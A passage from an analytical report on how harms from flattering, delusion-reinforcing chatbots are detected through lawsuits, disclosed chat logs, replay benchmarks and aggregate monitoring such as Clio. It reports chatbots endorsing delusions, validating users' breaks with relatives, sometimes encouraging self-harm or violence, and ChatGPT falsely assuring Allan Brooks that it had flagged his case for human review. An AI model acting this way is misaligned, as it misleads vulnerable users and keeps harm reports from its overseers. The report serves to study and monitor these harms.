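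An earlier case against Character.AI might have resolved some of this, but it settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. That left the public without a finding on whether the chatbot caused the death. Lawyers also disagree about what the judge decided before the settlement. The National Law Review reports that she treated the chatbot as a product for the purposes of the claims, whereas the Mondaq article, written from the defence side, describes the question as unresolved.

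If the cases go ahead, they could reveal far more than a newspaper can. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 people from the company, along with 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of documents. For now, the public mostly sees chats that the plaintiffs selected. OpenAI calls the excerpts in the Raine complaint selective and has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

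The motion needs careful reading. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls it a partisan presentation. The motion also gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and once misdates the Raine suit to August 2026, nine months after the motion itself.

### Which harms never become public

These routes tend to reveal severe harms. A relative looks through a phone because someone has died, a psychiatrist writes a note because someone is ill, and a lawyer takes a case because a court might award damages. In a suit over online gambling, a federal judge dismissed claims about addiction, holding that New York law requires physical injury for a product liability claim, according to Mondaq. Other courts may allow such claims, but a woman whose only harm is that she has lost touch with her sister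 would struggle to find a lawyer anywhere.

Someone also has to pursue the case. Families differ in whether they can get into the person's account, have the time and money to find a lawyer, and can bear to see the chats published. If a person who lived alone deleted the conversation before dying, there may be nobody who can link the death to a chatbot.

Each route probably brings different kinds of people to light. Lawyers have reason to choose plaintiffs with no history of mental illness, because OpenAI can blame the harm on such a history. Habib's family stresses that he was healthy. Psychiatric notes mainly cover people who were already ill. A reader who relied on the lawsuits might therefore conclude that chatbots make healthy people mentally ill, and one who relied on the notes that they endanger only people who are already ill. Some court cases are exceptions, including those of Soelberg,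 who had struggled with alcohol, and the California man with bipolar disorder.

The number of known cases therefore can't show how common the harm is. If K cases have become public, and each harmful case has a chance q of doing so, the true number is about

N = K / q

Fifty known cases would mean 500 in all if one in ten became public, and 50,000 if one in a thousand did. Nobody knows the actual share. It is probably much higher for a teenager's death than for a broken friendship, so the same multiplier wouldn't work for both.

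Nor can the cases show by themselves that a chatbot was the cause. Suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, as in late 2025, and that 9 in 100,000 of them die by suicide each year. That is roughly the world average, though ChatGPT's users may differ from the world's population. The expected number of deaths is

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year

even if the chatbot has no effect at all. Many of these people will have mentioned their troubles to it. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, many times the number of lawsuits so far. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent as many, but some families would still find terrible conversations on a phone. Families of people whom a chatbot helped to stay alive have nothing to sue over.

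These cases still have some value as evidence. A transcript in which a chatbot endorses a delusion proves that the chatbot can do so, and one documented failure is enough reason to fix the problem. A causal claim can also be more plausible when the user acted soon after the chatbot's messages. But to find out how often such messages change what people do, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who received different answers.

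Lawsuits from several places can also look more independent of one another than they are. The same two organisations filed all seven suits in November 2025, and one of them, the Tech Justice Law Project, had also prepared and filed the Raines' suit with another law firm. By then the two organisations were investigating dozens of other potential claims. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three more suits from Tech Justice Law in October 2026, one for the Habib family and two for living plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Hill and Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. The number of suits may be growing because harm is spreading, or because more people know which lawyers to contact.

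### Attorneys general and duties to report

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can act without waiting for a family to sue. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several smaller companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They demanded stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. By naming sycophancy, they treated it as a safety problem in its own right, including for adults.

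The letter came eight months after Raine's death. The officials cited at least six deaths, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide, so they were responding to the most severe outcomes, after relatives and lawyers had made similar cases public.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in its own state court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These eight suits are not separate discoveries, because the states coordinated them, used the same counsel and filed complaints that share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

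The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states argue OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They allege that OpenAI built the chatbot to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that this agreeableness leads it to reinforce delusions. They want courts to impose penalties and order changes to how ChatGPT works.

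A claim about misleading the public could be easier to prove than a claim about one death, because it concerns what the company knew and told its customers. It might therefore also cover milder harms, if internal documents show that OpenAI knew about them. But the published accusations mainly concern self-harm, violence and dangerous medical advice. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing information with parents or friends, which is closer to the problem of secrecy.

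OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The suits may again concern an older product. All the states' allegations could date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

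A duty to report could shorten these delays, because the developer often holds the evidence long before anyone else. In a case unrelated to flattery, OpenAI's systems flagged an 18-year-old's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence, and the company closed it. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators had recommended alerting the police and that senior staff overruled them, according to WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI denies important parts of this account. Either way, the police could have learned of the chats in time only if OpenAI had chosen to tell them.

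A legal duty to warn might have removed that choice, but it would need a trigger that reviewers can recognise, such as a plan to shoot people. A chatbot's assurance that a user is right about her sister does not qualify, and a law that required companies to report it would send the authorities a vast number of private family disputes.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. The reports start in July 2027 and would let the state learn that users were in danger without waiting for a family to come forward.

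The totals will still be hard to interpret. A company that gets better at recognising suicidal messages will make more referrals, so a rising number could mean more danger or better detection. The number of referrals also doesn't show how many users received unwarranted validation or what happened to them afterwards.

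## What disclosed chat logs show about signs that could have been caught

When users and families disclose their chats, researchers can check whether software scanning them at the time would have detected signs of trouble. Moore and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far.

### What the logs of 19 users contain

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran a survey where people who felt harmed by a chatbot could upload their chat logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details first. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events described in the chats. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why delusions appear in all 19.

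The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and about four in five of the chats were with GPT-4o. One person contributed more than 121,000 messages and another only 125. Around half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and around half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

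To describe so much text, Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, each defining something a user or chatbot might do in a message. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, the user's mental health, and harm to oneself or others. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match.

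Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with a marker of sycophancy at more than 80% in its text and more than 70% in a chart caption. Both figures are high, but the markers include restating what the user has just said, as any good listener does. The chatbot did this in 36.3% of its messages. Attributing grand significance to users or their ideas, which it did in 37.5% of its messages, is much closer to flattery. In one example, the chatbot called a user's idea the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

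The researchers also examined whether particular messages came before longer conversations. In simplified form, their regression was

log(messages remaining) = β · (code present) + γ · (position in the conversation) + constant

so a message with the code has e^β times as many messages after it as a similar message without it. For romantic interest, from either side, the conversation went on for more than twice as long. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it went on for more than 50% longer.

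These claims may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may prompt them. A monitoring program could use the claims as a warning in either case. Length alone would be a less reliable sign. One participant's longest conversation had 1,542 messages, but half of their 527 conversations had no more than about six, so a program that flagged only very long conversations would have missed most of that person's history.

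Some signs were explicit, including 69 messages the researchers confirmed as expressing suicidal or self-harming thoughts and 82 expressing violent thoughts about others. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's chart, but in 17% according to one passage in the text.

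### How well the software read the logs

Seven of the researchers checked the language model's work on 560 messages, with three people labelling each message. They reported agreement as kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of messages. Given how often each side said yes, they would have agreed on about 48.9% by chance, so

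κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The published figure for agreement between the software and the human raters is 0.566. Agreement among the humans, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.613. The software therefore agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with one another, and a better model could not improve much on these labels until people agreed more closely on what the codes mean.

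The check was also easier than real monitoring would be, because half of the 560 messages were ones that the model had already flagged. The other 280 were random messages from the same logs. The model flagged 49 of them, and the human majority disagreed with 30 of those flags, even though the researchers had selected the logs for delusions. The model also missed six of the 25 random messages that the majority thought it should have flagged.

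The model did better at detecting explicit danger. Two researchers read all 81 messages it marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. They also confirmed 82 of the 133 it marked as expressing violent thoughts. Nobody read every remaining message, so the number it missed is unknown. Moore and colleagues note that people have many euphemisms for suicide, and they had to revise the instructions repeatedly to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements. They recommend the tool only for broad statistics, or as a first filter before a person reads the messages.

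### The missing comparison group

Every participant in Moore and colleagues' study reported harm. Without logs from similar people who weren't harmed, nobody can tell which signs were specific to the harmed users. The researchers say their codes describe these participants and can't be used to classify a conversation as delusional.

How useful a marker is for detection depends on a ratio:

share of messages with the marker in harmful spirals / share with the marker in ordinary conversations

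The logs show only how common sycophancy is in spirals, not how common it is in other chats. If it appears in 80% of messages in spirals, it is a good warning sign if the rate elsewhere is 10%, but almost useless if that rate is 70%. For praise and agreement, the higher rate looks more realistic. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini validated the user in most of its answers to ordinary requests for advice. Their measure was different, but the result gives little reason to expect that validation is rare in harmless chats.

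Claims of sentience and talk of "awakening" are probably better signs, because they rarely come up in everyday chats. But novelists and philosophy students also discuss these topics, and one participant came to believe that a character was sentient after using the chatbot to write fiction. That participant's early chats may have looked like any other writer's.

In the quarrel between sisters, the chatbot's replies would probably match the codes for affirmation and for restating what the user said. Few of the other codes would fit, because the user doesn't believe that the chatbot is conscious or that she has discovered a new physics. The code for dismissing evidence against the user's preferred story might be more useful, but it can apply only if she mentions such evidence, like her sister's letter of apology.

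### The transcript of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner whose lawsuit appears in the table above, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's fate depended on him. He had no history of mental illness. His conversation with ChatGPT lasted 300 hours and exceeded a million words, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. He let go of these beliefs with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

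Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for almost four years, obtained Brooks's full transcript. He ran some of it through public classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed in March 2025 to study users' emotional well-being. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. More than 90% affirmed his uniqueness by telling him that he was a genius who could save the world.

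These tools existed two months before Brooks's crisis, so OpenAI had the means to detect what was happening. Zeff writes that it is unclear whether the company was using any such classifiers on conversations at the time. OpenAI had called the project with MIT a first step and hadn't committed to using the tools in its product. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

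The percentages, like the codes in the 19 logs, would mean more next to those for ordinary users. A chatbot may, for example, agree unwaveringly with someone whose spreadsheet formulas are all correct. But 90% is so high, and the praise so extreme, that a person who read even a few of the flagged messages would have seen the problem. In this case, a noisy classifier might have been enough to bring the conversation to a human reader.

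### What happened when Brooks reported it

Brooks recognised the delusion, blamed the chatbot for its part in it and tried to warn the company so that others wouldn't go through the same thing. A feedback system relies on harmed users to take these steps.

According to Adler's account, excerpted in the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. Brooks doubted this and asked whether it was telling the truth. It assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had manually triggered another. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

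ChatGPT had no way to do any of this. Its claims otherwise were so insistent that Adler, who knew how the systems worked, asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. The company confirmed that it hadn't. Adler also mentions another distressed user who believed he was reaching OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, which can't pass messages on.

A false promise like this can mislead the user and keep the company from receiving a report, because someone who believes it has no reason to report the problem again. Software may also have trouble catching these promises. Moore and colleagues have a code for chatbots that misrepresent what they can do, but their language model agreed with people on that code barely more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.08). A classifier that sees only text may lack information about which abilities the chatbot has. OpenAI has that information,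 so a simple rule against claiming to have filed a report might work better than a general classifier.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and explained that ChatGPT had urged him to contact government agencies and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored.

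He replied that this was a serious report of harm and asked for the legal or safety team. The next reply was a general message about chatbots making things up. It encouraged him to press thumbs-down on answers that were wrong or "otherwise problematic". Following that advice would have reduced his detailed account of three weeks to one negative vote among millions.

OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since worked with mental health experts to improve how the chatbot responds to people in distress. This response addresses the complaint about the chatbot better than the one about the support team.

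### Failures to detect and failures to act

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about Brooks's conversation during the three weeks in May. Afterwards, the company had his written report and didn't act on it. Better classifiers could have helped OpenAI notice the conversation, but they wouldn't have helped with the report, which needed trained staff with the authority to pass a case on.

Other cases also suggest that detecting danger is only part of the problem. On 25 April 2025, Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder, told ChatGPT that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. According to Nolan, its first replies appeared to encourage him before its safety filters took effect and it urged him to get help. That response went only to Taylor. His father called the police that day after an altercation, hoping officers would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation.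 They shot Taylor dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case suggests a similar limit. If ChatGPT did refer Adam Raine to outside help as often as the company claims, the signs of danger in his messages were clear enough for the chatbot to respond to them repeatedly. But those responses reached only Adam himself. Moore and colleagues found that many participants in their logs went through repeated crises, and so suggest that giving people a crisis line number may not be effective for everyone.

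The Tumbler Ridge families likewise blame OpenAI's decision not to call the police, not the software that flagged the account.

Adler recommends that companies run the classifiers they already have and search conversations by concept instead of keyword to find cases similar to a known type of failure. He also recommends better-staffed support teams and prompts that encourage users to start new chats more often, since OpenAI says its safeguards weaken in long ones. Zeff notes that GPT-5 includes a router that can send sensitive messages to a safer model, which lets a company act on a classifier's result without anyone reading the chat.

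A wrong guess by such a router does the user little harm, unlike a mistaken alert to her family. She might get a more careful answer than she needed. A company could therefore act on weak signs of flattery harm if the action were mild enough, such as having a less agreeable model answer the next message.

### Replaying the logs to newer models

*DelusionEval* uses disclosed logs to test newer models by putting them in the position of the original chatbot. The researchers cut the transcripts of 18 of the users into windows of up to 20 messages and looked for windows in which the chatbot showed a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. Eight people reviewed the candidates by hand. The final set has 589 different windows, covering 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour.

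For each user message in a window, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A second model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the reply shows the behaviour. The test then discards the reply and returns to the original transcript for the next message. A model's score for a behaviour is

replies that show it / all replies judged for it

The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives results for five of them, in per cent.

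| Model | Affirms the user | Attributes grand significance | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 97.9 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 88.6 | 45.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 22.3 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 62.3 | 37.4 |

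The scores come from windows chosen because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so they don't show how often a model endorses delusions in everyday use. The same selection makes the first row a poor baseline. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when given the same messages again, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. A drop is expected, because replies selected for being bad are usually worse than new replies from the same model. The original ChatGPT may also have had standing instructions and memories that the test lacks, in which case the test understates what happens in real products.

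The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and GPT-5.4 still improved on it, from 36.7% to 1.2%. OpenAI's progress wasn't steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies, about half the rate of the later GPT-4o. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. The researchers read one Qwen model's reasoning and found that it often justified the replies as role-play or creative writing.

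Affirmation fell far less than the endorsement of delusions, and GPT-5.4 still affirmed the user in 61.7% of replies. Some of that affirmation is probably warranted, since a person in distress may need encouragement and the code counts praise whether or not it is deserved. Still, developers seem to have made more progress in reducing the endorsement of beliefs that any outsider would recognise as false than in reducing agreement in general, which is the only kind that the user who breaks with her sister receives.

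Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 worse in some respects. With 350 earlier messages added before the window, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies, up from 30.0%. In a separate analysis, each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for the chatbot's earlier behavior in the conversation. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. A company that tests only short exchanges could therefore miss part of the risk to its heaviest users.

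The test used a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, so the scores don't cover models released since. The researchers also caution that a good score doesn't mean a model is clinically safe. All the windows come from 18 people, and the replacement names that protect their privacy sometimes look odd enough that a model might detect that it is being tested.

Fixed transcripts are also limited because the user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies. If the model being tested says the user has found no new mathematics, the user's next message still reads as if the model had agreed. The test can show whether a model will join a spiral that is already under way, but not whether it would have started one or whether a frank reply would have ended it.

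### Tests with simulated users

Simulated users avoid that problem by responding to what the chatbot writes. In Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in 2025, one language model plays the user and another judges the chatbot on nine kinds of behaviour. *DelusionEval* reports that every model Paech tested reinforced delusions to some extent, and criticises the nine categories as ad hoc.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions and isolated the user, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model held back, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. The main models rank in much the same order in *DelusionEval*, so the differences are less likely to be quirks of one test.

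But a simulated user can only be as varied as the person or program that writes it. *DelusionEval* reports that the real logs were highly individual, because each grew out of the user's own circumstances over a long time, and expresses doubt that simulations can easily produce anything similar. Even if a simulated user writes that the chatbot has opened its eyes, no belief has changed and nobody has lost a job or family or suffered any other harm, so the test can score only what the chatbot wrote.

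Most of these scripts also start from ideas that a judge can recognise as delusions. A script about an ordinary quarrel would be harder to score, but the researcher would know what the simulated user had left out, such as the sister's letter, which a real log wouldn't show. The researcher could count how often the chatbot asks whether the sister has tried to make contact, and how often it approves of the break without asking.

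## How conversations are studied in aggregate without people reading them

Disclosed logs come mostly from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, so they aren't evidence of how common such conversations are among everyone else. Measuring that requires studying ordinary conversations, which only the developers hold in large numbers. Employees could read a sample, but many users would object, and even a large team could read only a tiny share. Some developers have therefore turned to aggregate monitoring, in which software analyzes many conversations and reports only patterns and rates.

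### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study conversations in aggregate without people reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched.

Clio first has a language model read each conversation and answer a fixed question, such as what the user wanted help with. For the quarrel between sisters, the answer might be "The user asks for advice about a conflict with a relative." The researchers call these answers facets. Software can compute some facets directly, such as the number of turns.

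A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It picks k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. It is looking for groups that make this sum small:

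Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and cᵢ is the centre of its group.

Another model reads a sample of the answers from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and short summary for it. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model then checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information. Clio arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad cluster such as "writing assistance" and work down to a narrower one, such as help with a dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

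In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that it can identify a conversation's topic, which is much easier than judging whether the advice was good. If Clio groups conversations only by topic, sound and harmful advice about sisters will end up in the same cluster.

Clio's main advantage is that analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a kind of coordinated abuse that can be invisible in any single conversation. Flattery can be similarly hard to spot. One reply that approves of a user's break with a sister looks unremarkable, but a cluster of thousands of such conversations in which the chatbot almost always approves would be worth investigating.

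### What the privacy rests on

Clio protects privacy at four steps. The first model has instructions to leave private details out of its answers, Clio removes small clusters, the summarising model has similar instructions, and the last model audits the result. Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people, so the definition covers the sister as well as the user.

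Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests rather than a mathematical guarantee of privacy. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the clusters that remained at the end. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the output, but it is hard to apply to a system that writes free text.

Outside researchers Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could sometimes make the system reveal another person's private details. They tested the attack on their own copy of the system, using invented medical chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described several protections it was exploring. It also commissioned a privacy audit, in which the testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, and that only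 formal privacy guarantees would settle the question.

Privacy protections also make some harms harder to find. If Clio drops every cluster with fewer than, say, 50 conversations, a harmful pattern that occurs 30 times in the sample will either disappear or merge into a larger, vaguer cluster. An analyst could include more conversations in the sample, but couldn't read those 30.

### Grading 1.5 million conversations

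Sharma and colleagues built on Clio to measure how often Claude conversations could mislead people. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 62% of conversations at the time used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the rest used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

Grading every conversation with the best model would have been expensive, so the researchers first used the smaller Haiku model to remove those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

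Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales covered the distortion potential described earlier, for beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four covered "amplifying factors", which may make a user easier to mislead: treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for example during a personal crisis. Where the distortion potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or done something they later regretted.

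Opus then summarised the relevant behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers clustered the summaries as in Clio. This time the clusters described how the chatbot and the user behaved, so flattering and non-flattering advice could fall into separate clusters.

The grading instructions partly address the lack of a correct answer by having the model judge how confident the chatbot was, as well as whether its claims were true. A chatbot can't know what a user's sister secretly thinks, so a definite statement about her motives counts towards reality distortion. The model also takes into account how often this happens, how much is at stake and whether the user pushes back, and it excludes role-play. The drawback is that a confident guess counts against the chatbot even if it is right.

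These rules would probably leave the example in this report out of the published rates, which count only moderate and severe cases. To be rated moderate, a conversation needs either a sustained pattern of validation or a single instance where a lot is at stake, as in medicine or personal safety. The instructions list conflicts with friends as medium stakes, so a short exchange in which the chatbot approves of a user's break with a sister would probably be rated mild.

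### How far the grades can be trusted

To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus chose the same level as the person for 260 of them (74.29%) and came within one level for 337 (96.29%).

The second percentage is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels. A grader that calls a mild case moderate, or a moderate case severe, is still "within one level." If the labels were spread evenly, a program that chose levels at random would come within one level 62.5% of the time. A program that always answered "mild" would be more than one level off only on severe cases. One-level mistakes can also change the results, because the published rates count moderate cases but not mild ones.

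Sharma and colleagues tested the screen on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screen discarded about 12% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe distortion potential or an amplifying factor. This comparison measures how well the cheaper model predicts the more expensive model's findings. It can't identify conversations that both would misjudge, because no person labelled these 5,000.

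Small grading errors matter most for the rarest results. Opus graded about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those it assessed, as having severe reality distortion potential. If it wrongly marked one in 200 of all the graded conversations as severe, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Fifty test conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that low. The published confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is so large, but they account only for random variation in sampling, not for grading errors. The researchers warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

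The researchers checked actualized distortion even less thoroughly. They had only a handful of examples, so they adjusted the instructions until the results agreed with their own judgement on those.

### What the conversations contained

The table gives the main rates, and its last column applies each one to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues calculated the first two figures in that column, and the other two use the same arithmetic.

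| Finding | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

For the first row, the calculation is

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

The researchers call the figure of 100 million conservative, given how many people use ChatGPT. But the calculation assumes that other chatbots distort as often as Claude did that week, and the researchers expect rates to differ considerably between companies because their models and users differ. The figure of 76,000 counts conversations, not people, and these conversations carry a risk of harm that may not come about. Vulnerability describes the user's situation, which the chatbot may not have contributed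 to.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. Software development made up roughly 40% of use and had a rate below 1%, which pulled the overall average down. A developer that looked only at the average would miss the higher rates in personal conversations.

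Vulnerable users and those who depended on the chatbot were also more likely to have risky conversations. Among these conversations, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user treated the chatbot as an authority or was attached to it. These are correlations, and people whose beliefs are already becoming distorted may grow attached to a chatbot that agrees with them.

Sharma and colleagues had Opus label 132 cluster summaries, covering 7,200 conversations, to find out how reality distortion happened. As mentioned earlier, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was other people's thoughts and feelings. False precision, such as giving a percentage for something nobody could know, was the second most common mechanism, and outright invention was rare. Users typically asked for validation, got it and built on it, and the distortion grew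 over the course of most of these conversations.

These proportions are rougher than the prevalence figures because Opus labelled summaries of clusters, which were themselves written by a model from summaries of conversations. An average cluster here contained about 55 conversations, and if its summary mentioned sycophantic validation, all of them counted as cases of it.

Several clusters resemble the quarrel between sisters. In one about family relationships, the chatbot labelled parents, partners and other relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users they "did the right thing". Many users said they trusted its judgement, and they based major decisions about cutting off contact on it. In another, about marriages, the chatbot diagnosed abuse from one spouse's account. When users had second thoughts, it typically told them they were playing the abuse down, which contradicted them but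 reinforced their original story.

Some of those spouses surely were abusive, but a conversation about one could still count as having moderate distortion potential because the chatbot was so certain. The rate for relationship conversations therefore includes some deserved validation. It also leaves out short, mild exchanges that did harm. The researchers knew nothing about the people involved beyond what the users wrote, so nobody can say which error is larger.

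The figure most likely to be quoted, 0.076%, covers only severe reality distortion. In those clusters, the chatbot confirmed that government agencies were stalking the user, or that the user was a prophet. Both family clusters were graded moderate, so the figure excludes them. A reader who takes 0.076% as the rate of flattery harm would leave out most of the ordinary quarrels.

### Why the measured harm is a minimum

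Sharma and colleagues say that their rates of actualized distortion are probably a lower bound. Like the ratings, these rates miss users who act on the chatbot's advice and never return to report what happened. The researchers found no cases of actualized distortion in value judgments, but they point out that people can lose touch with their values for years before they notice.

They also examined each conversation separately. If a user asked for advice about her sister on Monday and opened a new chat on Friday to say she had cut off contact, neither conversation alone would show that the advice had led to her decision.

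Calling the rate a lower bound assumes that the cases the grader found were real. If it mistook many jokes, stories or long-held beliefs for harm, the true rate could be lower than the measured one. Missed cases seem to be the bigger problem, because much of what follows from a conversation happens outside it, but the checks were too limited to confirm this.

### Why the rates rose during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers couldn't draw random samples from earlier months. They measured the rise in distortion potential mentioned earlier, from late 2024 to late 2025, using the thumbs data, which the company keeps for longer. Distortion potential increased sharply around June. Actualized distortion rose in the summer and fell again towards the end of the period.

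Relationships and other risky subjects became more common in the rated conversations with Claude, which may explain part of the increase in the rates. That shift can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

The model may have changed for the worse. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the rise took several months, whereas a fault in a new model should appear as soon as people start using it.

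The users may have changed too. Signs of vulnerability increased considerably over the year. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives suddenly got worse. They think it more likely that users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or that more vulnerable people had started giving ratings.

A rise of this kind could even come from an improvement in the model. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are risky and 400 are complaints about broken code. If the next model halves the coding failures and nothing else changes, users will rate 800 conversations. The risky share rises from 5% to 6.25% (50 out of 800), although no more people are at risk.

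The researchers think that several of these causes probably worked together. To separate them, a company could grade a random sample of conversations every month and keep the results after deleting the text. The December 2025 sample could be the first in this series. The company could also give old and new models the same user messages to see how much of any change came from the model.

### OpenAI's study of emotional use

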